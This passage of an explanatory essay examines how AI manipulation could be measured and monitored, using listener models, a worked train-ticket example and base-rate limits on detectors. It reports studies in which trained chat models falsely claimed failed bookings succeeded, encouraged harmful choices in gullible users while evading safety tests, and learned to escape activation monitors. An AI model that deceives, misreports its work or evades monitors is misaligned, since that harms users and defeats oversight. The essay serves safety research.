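A listener model can supply the prediction, as Cicero's did for actions, if it represents beliefs and researchers can read it before the agent speaks.

The gap also requires the agent's own view of the claim, which a listener model doesn't contain. Deception probes that detect whether a model believes its statement would help, but they would have to cover claims that the agent only implies. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* measures something similar from outside, called belief misalignment:

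misalignment = (1/n) · (‖φ − b_end‖ − ‖φ − b_start‖)

Here φ lists the true facts, b_start and b_end are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, as estimated by another language model, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. If a seller leads a buyer to believe that a small house is spacious, the misalignment rises, whether the seller lied or just left things out. Across 60 dialogues, this measure correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the speaker was, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. With so few dialogues, its lead over the next best measure could be due to chance. It also compares the listener's beliefs with the truth instead of with the speaker's beliefs, so an honest mistake scores the same as a lie.

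To measure dependence, researchers have to change the listener model as well as read it. They could hold the predicted belief constant across the candidate messages and see whether the agent's choice changes. This avoids the trouble with C-4, which came from adding a sentence to the prompt, but steering has its own side effects.

A listener model can't settle the fourth question. It might predict that the listener would object, but that is the agent's guess and may be wrong. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what influence they want, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. But someone may approve afterwards because the manipulation worked, and neither method gives a monitor an answer during the conversation.

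### One conversation in four versions

A traveller misread the timetable and missed the 3:15 to Windsor, but thinks the train left early. They ask the station's assistant which ticket to buy for the 4:15. The assistant knows a £20 ticket is enough, but the station makes more money from a £35 flexible ticket.

| Version | Reply | Gap the assistant expects | Does its choice depend on the gap? | Would an informed traveller object? |
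|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | "The £20 ticket is all you need." | None | No | No |
| Tactful omission | The same advice, with no mention of the traveller's mistake | Traveller still thinks the train left early | Yes, to spare their feelings | Probably not |
| Open bargaining | "We earn more on the flexible ticket, so I'd like to sell you that. How about £30?" | Traveller doesn't realise it would accept £25 | Yes, to get a better price | Probably not |
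| Manipulation | "Inspectors have fined eleven people on this line today." (None of them had a ticket.) | Traveller doubts that the £20 ticket is valid | Yes, to sell the dearer ticket | Yes |

The assistant can predict the traveller's beliefs in all four versions, so the prediction alone cannot tell them apart. The gap distinguishes honest advice from the other three, and dependence adds no further distinction. Only the traveller's likely objection distinguishes manipulation from tact and bargaining.

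Dependence is still necessary, because the assistant can say the same sentence without intending to mislead. Suppose the traveller had asked whether inspectors had caught anyone today. The assistant might answer with the same remark about fines and foresee the same false impression. If it would have given this answer whatever the traveller came to believe, the false impression was a side effect, like Alice's car.

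Suppose the assistant in the manipulative version counts the extra £15 as 15 points and loses 2 points for an unhelpful reply. The traveller has a 5% chance of buying the flexible ticket after honest advice and an 80% chance after the remark about fines.

| Reply | Normal score | Score if the traveller will doubt the £20 ticket anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 | 0.80 × 15 = 12 |
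| Remark about fines | 0.80 × 15 − 2 = 10 | 0.80 × 15 − 2 = 10 |

The assistant normally chooses the remark, but it prefers honest advice when the doubt is certain to arise anyway. By the test of Ward and colleagues, it therefore made the remark in order to create the doubt.

A monitor can't interview an informed traveller, but it could use two rougher tests. It could check whether the assistant has disclosed its aim, as it does when bargaining. It could also remove the assistant's interest in selling the dearer ticket and see whether the reply changes. The assistant should then drop the manipulative remark but keep the tactful omission. Together, the tests classify all four versions correctly, but they would miss an agent that manipulates people for what it believes is their own good.

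### Models that learned to pick out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that is close to a test bed for these measurements. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. Other language models played its users and rated each conversation with a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chat model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

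| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool failed | To claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step | A pleasant experience after taking it | To leave out the bad consequences |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

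The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded encouragement, and a majority who didn't. Gameable users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This targeting also emerged when differences other than gullibility distinguished the groups.

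Standard safety tests did not detect this behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the model's scores for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from those of the original model. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. But the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. That question contains no false statement for a probe to detect.

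The main weakness is that the study used no real people, only simulated users that Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad behaviour. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, because only a few real users would need to reward such behaviour. Later data suggest that some real users do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Similar feedback taught the models in the simulation to manipulate, but these ratings don't show that Claude learned to do so.

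These experiments provide only some of the four measurements. Informed users would surely object to a false booking confirmation, and the failed tool call gives the model evidence that its claim is false. The model's replies also vary with who the user is. But a model could learn to encourage anyone who sounds gullible without predicting what they will believe, so the experiments don't show that the model makes such a prediction or that its replies depend on one.

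An auditor also cannot replace these measurements by counting manipulative tactics in the text. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies in which 10,101 people in the US, UK and India made choices about public policy, money or health, most of them after talking to Gemini 3 Pro. The model sometimes had instructions to use manipulative tactics, but how often it used them did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

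### Most flags would be false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are manipulative, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, give the general formula:

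precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

where precision is the share of flags that are right, π is the share of conversations that are manipulative, TPR is the share of those that the detector catches, and FPR is its false-alarm rate. For half the flags to be right at one in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. For 90% of them to be right, it would have to be about 0.01%.

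Current detectors that read only the text fall far short of this. Srivastav and colleagues had language models judge whether single replies contained any of ten kinds of hidden influence, such as emotional pressure or undisclosed advertising. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to their results.

| Detector | Caught | False alarms | Flags that would be right at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
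| Hypothetical | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1.6% |

GPT-4.1 did better when told which kind of influence to look for, but even then fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. The researchers also deliberately made the influence in these replies obvious. However, the ten kinds of influence include insecure code and excessive caution, which many definitions of manipulation would leave out, so the results may not carry over exactly to a narrower detector.

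The figure of one in 1,000 is a guess, but it is close to the measured rate of a related problem. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076%. Most of this came from Claude agreeing too readily with the user, so the rate of intentional manipulation could be much lower. The rate also varies by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. If 8% of conversations were manipulative, 89% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct.

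An auditor could therefore use a user model to decide which conversations to check, even if it can't identify manipulation. In the experiment where 2% of users were gameable, about 66% of flags would be right if the auditor checked everyone and the model manipulated all of those users and nobody else. The figure would be 99% if the auditor could use the model's estimates of its users to find a group in which half the conversations were manipulative. But this requires an estimate of gullibility, which is harder to get than one of age or gender. An estimate of trust may not be enough, because inferred trust closely matched inferred good intentions in the Llama model that Holmov and colleagues studied.

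Running a second detector on each flagged conversation would also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the conversations that both detectors flagged would be manipulative. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a tactful omission or a hard bargain that wrongly triggers one detector may well trigger the other.

Flags are more useful for judging a model than for judging one conversation. If the share of manipulative conversations doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the number of flags per million conversations would rise from about 10,940 to 11,880. An auditor would notice the increase, which is far larger than chance would produce, even though most of the flags would still be wrong. But a change in what users talk about could have the same effect, so the auditor would have to compare similar conversations.

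Missed cases may matter out of proportion to their number, because a detector that catches 95% of manipulation overall could still miss every case involving one small group of important people. The calculation also assumes that the model has not learned to avoid the detector. In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) showed that models can be trained to escape activation monitors.

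### Manipulation without a prediction

An agent might manipulate people out of habit, without predicting how they will respond. If encouraging gullible users earned a thumbs up in training, the model may have learned to do it for that reason alone. A flag that relied on reading a prediction of the user's response would miss this kind of manipulation.

To test whether the trained model in the booking setting lies because of what the user will believe, researchers could tell it that the airline has already emailed the user about the failed booking. If that is why it lies, it now has little reason to. If it still claims success, the lie is probably a habit, though the model might also have failed to take in the new information. Such a habit should be easier to catch from outside the model, since it continues when it no longer works, but a long con would be difficult to sustain by habit alone.

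Habitual manipulation still harms people, so monitoring listener models could only supplement tests of what happens to users. Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't require intention, so it would cover habitual lies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures how far users' beliefs shift, and this measure also works when the model didn't predict the shift.

### Agents that believe what they say

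If an agent believes its own misleading claims, there is no gap between what it believes and what it says. Williams and colleagues saw signs of this when they let a trained model reason in private before replying. The model almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, even though it had not practiced written reasoning during training. It often also planned to manipulate the user for their own good. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that such motivated reasoning can emerge in ordinary reinforcement learning, with no training pressure on the reasoning itself. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues more generally that probes can miss models that sincerely endorse what they do.

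When the facts are known, an auditor can compare the listener's expected belief with the truth instead of with the agent's belief. This would catch a manipulator that believes its own claims, but it would also flag every honest mistake. It may be better to check whether the agent's belief stays the same from one listener to the next. Williams and colleagues gave the same user either gameable or independent character traits, and the model's private reasoning changed to match the traits. Sincerity does little to excuse a model that concludes a drug is safe enough only when the person asking is easily led. This check would miss an agent that gives everyone the same sincere but false advice, though such an agent may be better described as mistaken than as manipulative.

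### Whether a model can intend anything

Some researchers object to applying the word "intention" to language models. Carroll and colleagues say their use of it implies nothing about whether a system has a mind or moral status. Ward and colleagues define intention by behaviour alone, but they acknowledge that their definition could apply to a very broad range of systems, since it requires only that a system adapt when an outcome changes. They think it fits best when a system consistently acts like a rational agent, and that it is unclear how far language models do.

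A monitor can largely avoid this dispute. If an assistant mentions fines only when doing so will create a false doubt, and stops when the doubt would arise anyway, its operator has good reason to intervene, whatever the assistant's state is called. The word matters more for deciding who is to blame. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a court could infer an AI system's intention from the aims of its designers, its users or the product itself, or could instead ask whether someone should have foreseen the harm. None of these approaches requires reading the model's activations, but a company whose own monitor kept flagging its assistant would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.
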